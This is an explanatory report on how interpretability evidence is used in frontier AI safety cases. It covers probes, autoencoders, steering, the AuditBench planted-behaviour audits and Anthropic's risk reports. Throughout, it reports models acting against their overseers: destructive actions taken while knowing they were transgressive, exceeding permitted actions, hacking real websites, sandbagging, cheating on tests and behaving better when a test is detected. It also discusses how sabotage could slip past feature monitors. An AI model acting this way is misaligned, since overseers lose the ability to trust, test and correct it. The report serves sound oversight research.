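Each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in a given text. People or another language model then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

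Inspecting a model's features with an autoencoder can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. But a positive finding shows only that a pattern was active, and the pattern's label is somebody's interpretation. A feature labelled "deception" might also respond to a novel about a con man. Finding nothing doesn't rule out a problem, because the autoencoder may never have learned a feature for it, or it may lie in the error term, the unlabelled part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

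Basu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Qwen and found that 3,695 of them, almost a quarter, were statistically associated with hazards. With so many features associated, the result does little to show where the model represents hazards. Their autoencoder was a weak example of the method because no ready-made one existed for Qwen and they trained it on only the 400 cases.

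### Steering

Probes and autoencoders find patterns that accompany a behaviour. To test whether a pattern causes the behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model is running:

*new activations = old activations + α × v*

The direction *v* might be the average difference between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed, and *α* sets the strength of the push. When Basu and colleagues pushed Qwen hard in this direction, it caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed before and missed 4 of the 65 it had caught. At a tenth of that strength, it caught 5 new hazards and missed 5 it had caught before, while with a push in a random direction both numbers were 7.

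The comparison with a random push matters because any large disturbance will change some answers. In a second model, built around labelled medical concepts, the researchers switched off the concepts related to each hazard. This corrected 17 of 85 misses but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong, and switching off random concepts did about as well. A regulator shown a successful steering experiment should therefore ask what a random change did. Some of Qwen's apparent corrections may also have been changes of wording, because the better keyword program counted about 40 of the 79 misses as catches even without steering.

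Turning up the 20 autoencoder features most associated with hazards changed none of Qwen's results. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers made up for the change, though a poor autoencoder could also explain it. A failed attempt to steer the model therefore does not show that a feature is harmless. Simpler methods can often change a model's behaviour. Konrad and colleagues cite a comparison in which rewriting the prompt and further training both beat autoencoder methods.

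### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows the steps a model takes from a particular input to its output. The earlier password example, in which a researcher restored one layer's activity at a time, used a basic form of this technique. In 2025 Anthropic published a more ambitious version for large commercial models. This version replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute and graphs which features influenced which others. For a prompt about a patient taking two drugs that interact, the graph might show a path from the drugs' names, through a feature for bleeding, to the advice to call a doctor.

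The graph is stronger evidence if breaking one of its links in the real model changes the answer. Even then, it describes only the cases someone traced, and the model may process a message with different wording differently.

| Technique | What a positive finding shows | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about the problem | The problem may take a form unlike the probe's examples |
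| Sparse autoencoder | A pattern that people have linked to a concept was active | The autoencoder may have no feature for the problem, or a mislabelled one |
| Steering | The pattern affects behaviour, if random changes do not have the same effect | Other parts of the network may have compensated |
| Circuit tracing | One route from input to output in the traced cases | Other routes and other inputs |

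### Searching for planted problems

Exercises with planted flaws, like the one in Amodei's essay, show how often such tools catch a problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier exercises with human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. In the other, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

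Human teams cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a stricter method on half. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

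The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, and it did not look inside the target.

Tools that used the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stricter training, these tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

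A tool can make an investigation worse by supplying false leads. Steering the models towards honesty cut the agent's success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them. The autoencoder did better in one case, where the agent discovered a model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone. However, two methods that needed no internal access reached 15. In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder returned features related to the format of such problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

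These rates may be too high for problems that arise naturally, because narrow training of this kind can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. They may also be too low for a better investigator, since Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools.

### Findings in released models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's 2026 cards include several findings from inside models that people use. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. This is useful because stating a rule more clearly can correct a model that lacks information about it, but will do less for a model that already represents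 the rule and breaks it.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on tests in which Mythos 5 went beyond what it was allowed to do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The next card for the series, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The interpretability finding in June had pointed to the right kind of problem, but Anthropic raised the risk rating only in response to observed behaviour.

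Interpretability has contributed more to finding out whether models recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every behavioural check and still be dangerous in use. Its written reasoning may not mention the test, so Anthropic also examines activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of test transcripts. The card also describes experiments in suppressing the internal representation of being tested, which is a way to check whether it affects behaviour. In another model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

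The latest figures are for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November and describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The April figure of 29% used a different measure, so it cannot be compared with these figures to show a trend.

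The blogger cheema objects that the 43% does not show how the choices changed, or by how much. An outside experiment partly answers this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls this result, from a few days' work on a single task, very tentative. The experiment required no access to the model's internals, but it could only measure the effect of announcing a test, whereas interpretability can detect awareness that arises without an announcement.

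Outsiders cannot easily check the internal findings. Simula's review of the June card, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that some headline results depend on in-house methods or on configurations unavailable to the public, which is common across the industry.

### Detection, false alarms and coverage

A policy-maker who reads that a developer looked inside a model and found nothing needs three numbers to interpret the statement, including the detection rate for the problem at issue, and seldom gets any of them. *AuditBench* provides detection rates, but they range from an average of 22.2% for the hardest models to 51.3% for the easiest. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of these models a future frontier system will resemble. An AUROC is not a substitute for a detection rate, because it does not specify the alarm threshold.

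The false-alarm rate is just as important, but *AuditBench* could not measure it for whole models because every model had a planted behaviour. Including a few unaltered models among the 56 would have shown how often the agent wrongly reports a planted behaviour. When problems are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Among the real patient messages in Basu and colleagues' study, Qwen's replies wrongly flagged 18 of the 188 harmless ones, which is under 10%. But they caught only 3 of the 12 hazards, so 18 of the 21 alarms were false. A probe that monitors millions of conversations for rare deception would have the same problem.

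The remaining number is the share of the model's behaviour that the method accounts for. For an autoencoder, researchers can estimate part of this share by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. The share also depends on which inputs they examine. The autoencoder tool in *AuditBench* read one layer of the network on 50 general prompts. A model that flatters only Anthropic researchers may never show that behaviour on such prompts, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent find it.

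*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that the field still lacks agreed standards and clear signals of success, so developers have no common format for reporting these numbers. Developers could still state their coverage, as Barez and colleagues recommend, by publishing the prompts and layers they examined.

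## How do developers use interpretability evidence in safety cases?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of frontier models have started to publish such arguments, and some include interpretability findings. In 2024 Anthropic published an outline of a safety case that would rely almost entirely on these findings. It has relied on them much less in the arguments it has since made about real models.

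### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car making to health care have since adopted them. For example, the operator of a nuclear plant may have to show that the reactor will stay cool if the electricity grid fails. The claim is that the cooling pumps will keep running. The argument is that the plant has two diesel generators, either of which can power the pumps. The evidence is a test record in which each generator failed to start once in 100 attempts, which suggests that both will fail together only once in 10,000.

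That last figure depends on the assumption that whatever stops one generator will not stop the other. If both are in the same basement, a single flood could stop them both, and more test starts would not reveal the problem. If the operator has to write the assumption down, a reviewer can ask where the generators are.

Anthropic adopted a similar requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing increasingly capable models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" for any model that passed a capability threshold. The document would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend, and explain how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's safety framework also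 calls for a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must explain in writing why they consider a model's risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires risk summaries, which are less demanding.

### An argument from silent features

The simplest safety case for a weak model is that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Roger Grosse considered what a developer could argue once that is no longer true in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), a post on Anthropic's research blog. ASL-4 is one of the higher risk levels in Anthropic's policy. One sketch uses interpretability to address sabotage, in which a model secretly damages the organisation using it or undermines people's oversight. The argument has four steps:

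1. Researchers look for features inside the model that would indicate something like an "intent to carry out a harmful plan".
2. They train some models to misbehave on purpose, known as model organisms, and switch the features off. If the sabotage stops, they conclude that it depended on those features.
3. The developer monitors the features while people use the real model. If they become active, staff examine the session in detail, and if this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
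4. As long as the features stay silent, the developer concludes that the model is not committing sabotage.

The conclusion follows only if sabotage always activates the features. Grosse's sketch includes this assumption explicitly, as the claim that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering the monitor. He did not present the claim as established, and wrote that none of his sketches "fully succeeds" in addressing the risk.

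The sketch depends on several unproven assumptions. One is that a model cannot learn to control its own activations if its training never rewards it for doing so. Grosse thought it implausible that a model would learn this, but noted that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption and that it was unclear how. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a reader suggested asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as inactive as possible, then testing whether larger models do this better.

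Another assumption is that researchers can find the right features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a useful alarm must almost never go off in ordinary use, but methods such as sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in their training text. Researchers would therefore have to learn the features from unusual material, such as written examples of harmful behaviour, and hope that the same features became active when the model itself misbehaved. A feature for deception might be easier to find, since models deceive harmlessly when they play a crooked car salesman, but it would also set off the alarm whenever they played such a role. A commenter, apparently Grosse, agreed that finding suitable features was an open problem and suggested that a combination might work better, such as a feature for harmful plans being active while features for fictional characters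 are not.

The model organisms also have to resemble a model that became dangerous by accident. The sketch proposes contests in which one team builds a misaligned model and tries to get it past the monitor. A LessWrong reader said the sketch plans for only three model organisms, and guessed that even if the monitor caught all three, there would be roughly a one-third chance of the monitoring failing completely in real use. Three successes are weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only 70% of misaligned models would catch all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%).

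The most serious objection is that the known features may not be necessary for sabotage. Switching off a feature can show that one model organism needed it for one kind of sabotage. But another reader argued that a different combination of features might produce the same behaviour, or that the behaviour might fall into one of the gaps in feature methods described earlier. The reader also expected the evidence to weaken over time, because more intelligent systems would find more ways to sabotage.

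One commenter in the discussion described what would make the argument persuasive. A single feature would have to be necessary for every act of sabotage by a varied and realistic set of model organisms. Researchers would also have to find it without searching through many of those acts for a good match, because a feature chosen to fit the test cases may not fit any others. The commenter would then be more than about 80% confident of catching any particular attempt, which could cut the risk more than fivefold if the developer shut the model down after catching one. But they thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature, and worried that it would raise too many false alarms.

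### A first risk report without interpretability

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of its affirmative case, covering Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because "safety case" might suggest they had shown that the risk was below a preset level. The report only described the risk as they saw it. They knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer.

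Anthropic (2025) claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The first claim supports the second, because a model that often makes mistakes would also make mistakes when hiding its actions. The second supports the third, because a model that cannot reliably hide a dangerous goal would probably have revealed it during testing.

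The testing consisted of well over a dozen kinds of behavioural evaluation and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. Anthropic did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way". It still rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions as very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, endorsed the rating but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

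Some of the evidence came from the model's written reasoning. METR's questions showed that this evidence was weaker than it appeared, because Anthropic's training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Internal miscommunication had obscured this, and Anthropic changed its practices for newer models. Anthropic also expected interpretability to become more useful because it could offer "firmer assurances" that a model was not deliberately undermining its tests.

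Ideally, a developer would have three separate arguments, each sufficient on its own: that the model can't do serious harm, that it has no inclination to, and that safeguards would stop it. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports that this approach was inadequate for today's models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Anthropic's safety case therefore relies on several claims together. The company did not consider its general claims sufficient on their own, and warned that weakening any one of its main supports could substantially raise the risk.

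### Several person-weeks inside Claude Opus 4.6

Interpretability became part of Anthropic's argument in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The report makes four claims, the first three of which concern "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful goals that the model pursues consistently across many situations.

1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is unlikely to have such goals.
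2. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has a limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans, so safeguards would make ambitious harm very difficult.

Anthropic lists four sources of evidence for the second claim: interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing. It also uses interpretability investigations in two ways to support the third claim.

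One use of interpretability evidence is to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both normally and with steering meant to suppress features that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. If the model behaves equally well under both conditions, its good behaviour is less likely to depend on that belief. But the same result would appear if the steering had failed to suppress the belief.

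The other is an open-ended search, in which interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It did not think the work would catch misbehaviour that appeared only in contexts the researchers had not studied.

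The word "likely" reflects expert judgement, and Anthropic gives no detection rate for these investigations. It had tested its automated behavioural audit, which correctly identified the unusual behaviour in seven of ten older models instructed to act strangely. In another test, the audit flagged all four models trained to be subtly misaligned. Both tests used models weaker than Opus 4.6, but they did check whether the audit could detect known problems.

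Anthropic acknowledged these limits. It wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying a model in isolation, just as neuroscience cannot yet rule out deception in humans. A policy-maker who read only the second claim would not learn this. They would see a mention of "interpretability investigations" but not how long these took or what they would probably miss, and so could become more confident than the full text supports.

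### METR's doubts about the tests

METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to find a problem that existed. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were others.

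Anthropic acknowledged that test awareness had a moderate effect on how Opus 4.6 behaved, but thought that better tests, interpretability tools and observations of real use kept this awareness from hiding any important problem. METR was less confident, and recommended deeper investigation of both test awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning. Its main doubt concerned the problem that Anthropic had used steering to address, although the executive summary of its review does not mention interpretability.

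METR was also more confident in its agreement because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A developer deciding whether to release a new model does not yet have this kind of evidence.

### Two pillars for Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reorganised the argument around two questions: whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. As evidence on the first question, Anthropic listed its alignment audit, early use inside the company, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Interpretability is not listed separately, although it can contribute through the audit. Anthropic also wrote that its "limited" interpretability work on recent models gave it further reassurance.

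Some of Anthropic's older arguments had become weaker. Mythos Preview could often do tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, so Anthropic could rely less on the model being unreliable. It also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models, because Mythos Preview was such a large advance on Opus 4.6. One test measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote out long chains of thought, the success rate was 3.8% for Mythos Preview, up from about 0% for earlier models. In 8% of training episodes, a technical error had also let the model's private reasoning affect its reward, which could have taught it to leave some things out of the written reasoning. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

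The report also uses interpretability to define what Anthropic is trying to estimate. Anthropic suggests roughly measuring how coherent a model's misalignment is by the share of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computations, as judged by someone with "perfect interpretability". Nobody can measure this share today, so Anthropic has to estimate a property of the model's internal workings mostly from its behaviour.

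### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". The system card of 1 September gave the same rating.

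*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the report is 186 pages long and treats misalignment more formally than its other two threats, automated research and chemical or biological weapons. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic breaks the risk down:

*risk = sum of (probability × harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented)*

The sum covers three kinds of misalignment: those Anthropic knows about, unknown kinds that affect the model's behaviour broadly, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on the estimates. For the two unknown kinds, Anthropic has to estimate the probability of something it has not observed.

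Many of these estimates depend on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities". According to thezvi, the evidence is that they are poor at reasoning out of sight, keeping things out of their chains of thought, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and deliberately do badly on. Thezvi is somewhat reassured on this point by "NLA evidence", which probably refers to natural-language autoencoders, tools that translate a model's activations into text.

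Thezvi broadly agrees that pervasive misalignment is unlikely but doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice serious trouble. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This was a failure of ordinary monitoring, which most of the argument relies on far more than interpretability.

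### Taking the interpretability evidence away

One way to see how much interpretability contributes is to remove it from each argument.

| Argument | What interpretability contributes | What would fall without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse's sketch, 2024 | The alarm, and the tests of whether it works | The whole argument |
| Opus 4, October 2025 | Nothing significant | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | One of four sources for finding no dangerous goals, and a check on test awareness | Part of the second and third claims, but probably not the rating |
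| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Added reassurance from recent models, and any findings in the alignment audit | Little of the main argument |
| August 2026 report | Some reassurance that covert abilities are not distorting the tests | Some support for a claim on which many others depend |

The entries for 2026 are judgements, because Anthropic does not state how its confidence would change without the interpretability work. The Opus 4 report suggests that the Opus 4.6 rating would stand without it, since Anthropic gave Opus 4 much the same rating without these tools. But Opus 4 was easier to assess. It showed clear written signs of recognising a test in about 5% of the conversations in the automated audit, and Anthropic saw little change in its behaviour when it did. Anthropic could not offer that reassurance for Opus 4.6, so it had more need of a check on test awareness that did not rely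 on what the model wrote.

Losing the interpretability evidence would also matter more for some dangers than for others. For each of eight ways Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic rated how much protection came from the model's lack of harmful inclinations and how much from monitoring. To run a copy of itself outside Anthropic's control, for example, the model would have to get past security systems. Anthropic rated monitoring as a moderate protection against this and detection as highly likely, and these barriers would remain without the interpretability evidence.

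Anthropic had much less protection against the model quietly doing poor work on safety research. Each bad decision could look like an ordinary mistake, and Anthropic rated monitoring as a weak safeguard against this risk. The company relied mainly on evidence that the model had no tendency to behave this way, and interpretability was one of the few sources of such evidence that did not depend on the model's behavior.

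Barez and colleagues recommend using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, and Anthropic's reports broadly follow that advice. Barez and colleagues also ask whether people could do the same safety work as well without interpretability. Anthropic could partly answer that question by repeating the *AuditBench* comparison with its own investigators and publishing the results.

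## How much weight should a regulator give to interpretability evidence?

Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no dangerous goals. It thought the search was likely, though not certain, to have caught any that were active in many contexts. A regulator has to decide how far this should lower her own estimate of the risk, and she cannot calculate that without a more precise probability than "likely".

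### The arithmetic of a clean result

Let *p* be the probability that a model has a hidden fault before anyone inspects it. The detection rate *d* is the probability that the inspection flags a faulty model, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the probability that it flags a sound one. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is:

*p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

The fraction's numerator is the share of models that are faulty and pass the inspection, and its denominator is the share of all models that pass. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are faulty and the inspection wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, so 810 of the 900 sound models pass.

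| Detection rate | Faulty models that pass | All models that pass | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 820 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 860 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 10% |

In the last row, the inspection flags faulty and sound models equally often, so the regulator learns nothing from it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby weigh evidence by subtracting its probability if the claim is false from its probability if the claim is true, then dividing the difference by the sum of the two probabilities. The three inspections score 0.8, 0.29 and 0, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat evidence that scores zero as having no value.

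A regulator who assumes a detection rate of 90% when the true rate is 10% will estimate the risk at 1.2%, although the evidence warrants an estimate of 10%. This false assurance can arise without anyone misleading her, because she only has to guess a detection rate that the developer never measured.

The starting probability of a fault matters just as much. If the regulator initially thought a fault was 50% likely, a clean result from even the best of these inspections would leave a 10% chance of one. Two regulators who start with different probabilities can therefore interpret the same result correctly and still disagree about releasing the model.

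The formula is more useful for showing which number is missing than for producing a reliable risk figure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the tests moderately confirmed that the model was poor at the stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use.

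### Two tests that miss the same faults

Developers seldom rely on a single inspection. Suppose a probe and a behavioural test each miss half of all faults. If their errors, including false alarms, are unrelated, together they miss a quarter of faults, and a model that passes both in the example above has a 3.3% chance of a fault. If they make the same errors on the same models, together they still miss half, and the chance is 5.8%, the same as after one test.

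*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of them can fail in the same ways. They did not include safety evaluations, so their result only suggests that inspections might have the same problem.

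Safety engineers have studied this problem for longer. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety claim supported by both software testing and a proof that the software met its specification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt by two-thirds. But an error in the specification could undermine both kinds of evidence, since the testers might use the same specification to judge whether the software had behaved correctly. Littlewood and Wright call independence "extremely elusive" and advise scepticism when someone claims 99% confidence by combining two arguments that each justify 90%. In some versions of their model, favourable new evidence reduced confidence in the claim, though they took no position on whether this happens with real experts.

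If a developer tuned a probe and a behavioural audit on the same planted problems, both might work well on those problems and miss problems unlike them. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to how independent the evidence is. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.

### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. Nanda rejects that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a 2025 essay written in a personal capacity. The essay argues that people who hold the view notice every flaw in behavioural tests but overlook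 equally deep flaws in interpretability.

Those flaws include tools that miss features, interpretations that can't be checked against a known right answer, and a long tail of messy computations that nobody has explained. Nanda finds it especially hard to see how anyone could prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. A researcher would have to decide whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model was enough. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find misalignment reveals little.

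Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To bring the 10% risk in the table down to 0.1%, an inspection with the same false-alarm rate would need a detection rate of about 99.2%. The best average for any group of models in *AuditBench* was 51.3%.

Nanda still wants interpretability as a layer of defence, because even an inaccurate method helps if it misses different faults from the other layers. For example, if 20 of 100 faulty models recognise and pass every behavioural test, a set of tests that catches 90% of the other 80 misses 28 models in total. Adding a second set that is equally good, and independent of the first on those 80, would reduce the misses to about 21, because it cannot catch the 20 either. Adding instead an internal check that catches only 40% of faults of either kind would reduce them to about 17.

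The comparison reverses if the internal check catches only 20%, which leaves about 22 misses. So a regulator who accepts the argument for adding a layer still needs to know its detection rate. Nanda makes one large exception to this pessimism. If advanced AI systems do large amounts of safety research, they might find methods that nobody can now foresee.

### Authorising a use without understanding the mechanism

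Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding an AI system's mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for allowing an organisation to use it for a particular purpose. They accept that evidence about a model's internals is relevant, but they call treating it as the decisive condition the "open-box fallacy".

A regulator does not need interpretability evidence when someone can check the output independently. For example, a proof-checking program can confirm a mathematical proof whether or not anyone knows how the model found it. Interpretability evidence is also not enough on its own, because a hospital could understand its diagnostic model perfectly and still have nobody checking whether its accuracy is declining, no named person responsible and no way for patients to object. Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems to surgeons, whom societies license without a theory of how they think.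 Licensing depends on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw the licence.

The second half of the argument is hard to dispute, but the first half holds only where checking is possible. A lender can eventually see which borrowers repaid, whereas a developer whose model writes safety research cannot easily tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

The comparison with surgeons weakens here too, because a hospital can notice a bad surgeon after a limited number of patients are harmed, while many copies of one model can repeat the same fault at once. Withdrawing permission after a catastrophe is too late. Outside checks are also often limited. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 9% of the documents contained a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

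They concede much of this in the case of deception. They call looking inside the model "plausibly the most direct signal" of deceptive goals, and accept that such evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. Their remaining claim about frontier models is that a good internal inspection cannot replace monitoring, accountability and the power to withdraw a model.

### Models that recognise a test

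Santos-Grueiro (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from test awareness. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* proves that, under stated assumptions, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot establish that a model is aligned if the model can adjust its behaviour to signs of being tested, because a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only in tests may produce the same results. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model to comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it did not.

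Under the formula, a behavioural test's detection rate for such a model falls to its false-alarm rate. More tests of the same kind would not help. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying alignment would require information beyond inputs and outputs, which could include signals from inside the model.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives, but the methods in use can only describe behaviour. Behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model shows a particular bias. For hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu consider internal evidence necessary but not yet mature enough to settle the matter.

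Behavioural tests have limits, but this does not show that inspecting a model's internals works, and researchers can still examine only part of a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* calls the problem of credibly claiming that a model has no dangerous mechanisms "largely unsolved", even when the model's weights are public.

Behavioural evidence can also be improved. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested, or setting traps that look like real use. The proof covers models that can detect some sign of the test, and a disguised test may give fewer signs. In *AuditBench*, the most successful tool did not use the model's internals.

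Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports one specific claim in three ways. For the claim that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, the developer would first train a probe to recognise requests for such help from the model's activations. Next, it would identify components whose removal makes the model refuse less often. Finally, it would show that the relevant mechanism appeared during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three analyses in a secure computing environment and publish the results even if the analyses failed.

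They recognise that this could replace one kind of weak assurance with another, since a probe can give the same result every time without measuring what matters. They answer that agreement between three methods is stronger evidence than any one of them. That is true only to the extent that the methods fail independently, and all three would depend on the same definition of a dangerous request. The example also involves showing that a refusal mechanism is present. The format is much less suited to showing that a hidden objective is absent, even though that is the claim Seth and Sankarapu say behavioural tests cannot support.

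### Criticism of safety cases

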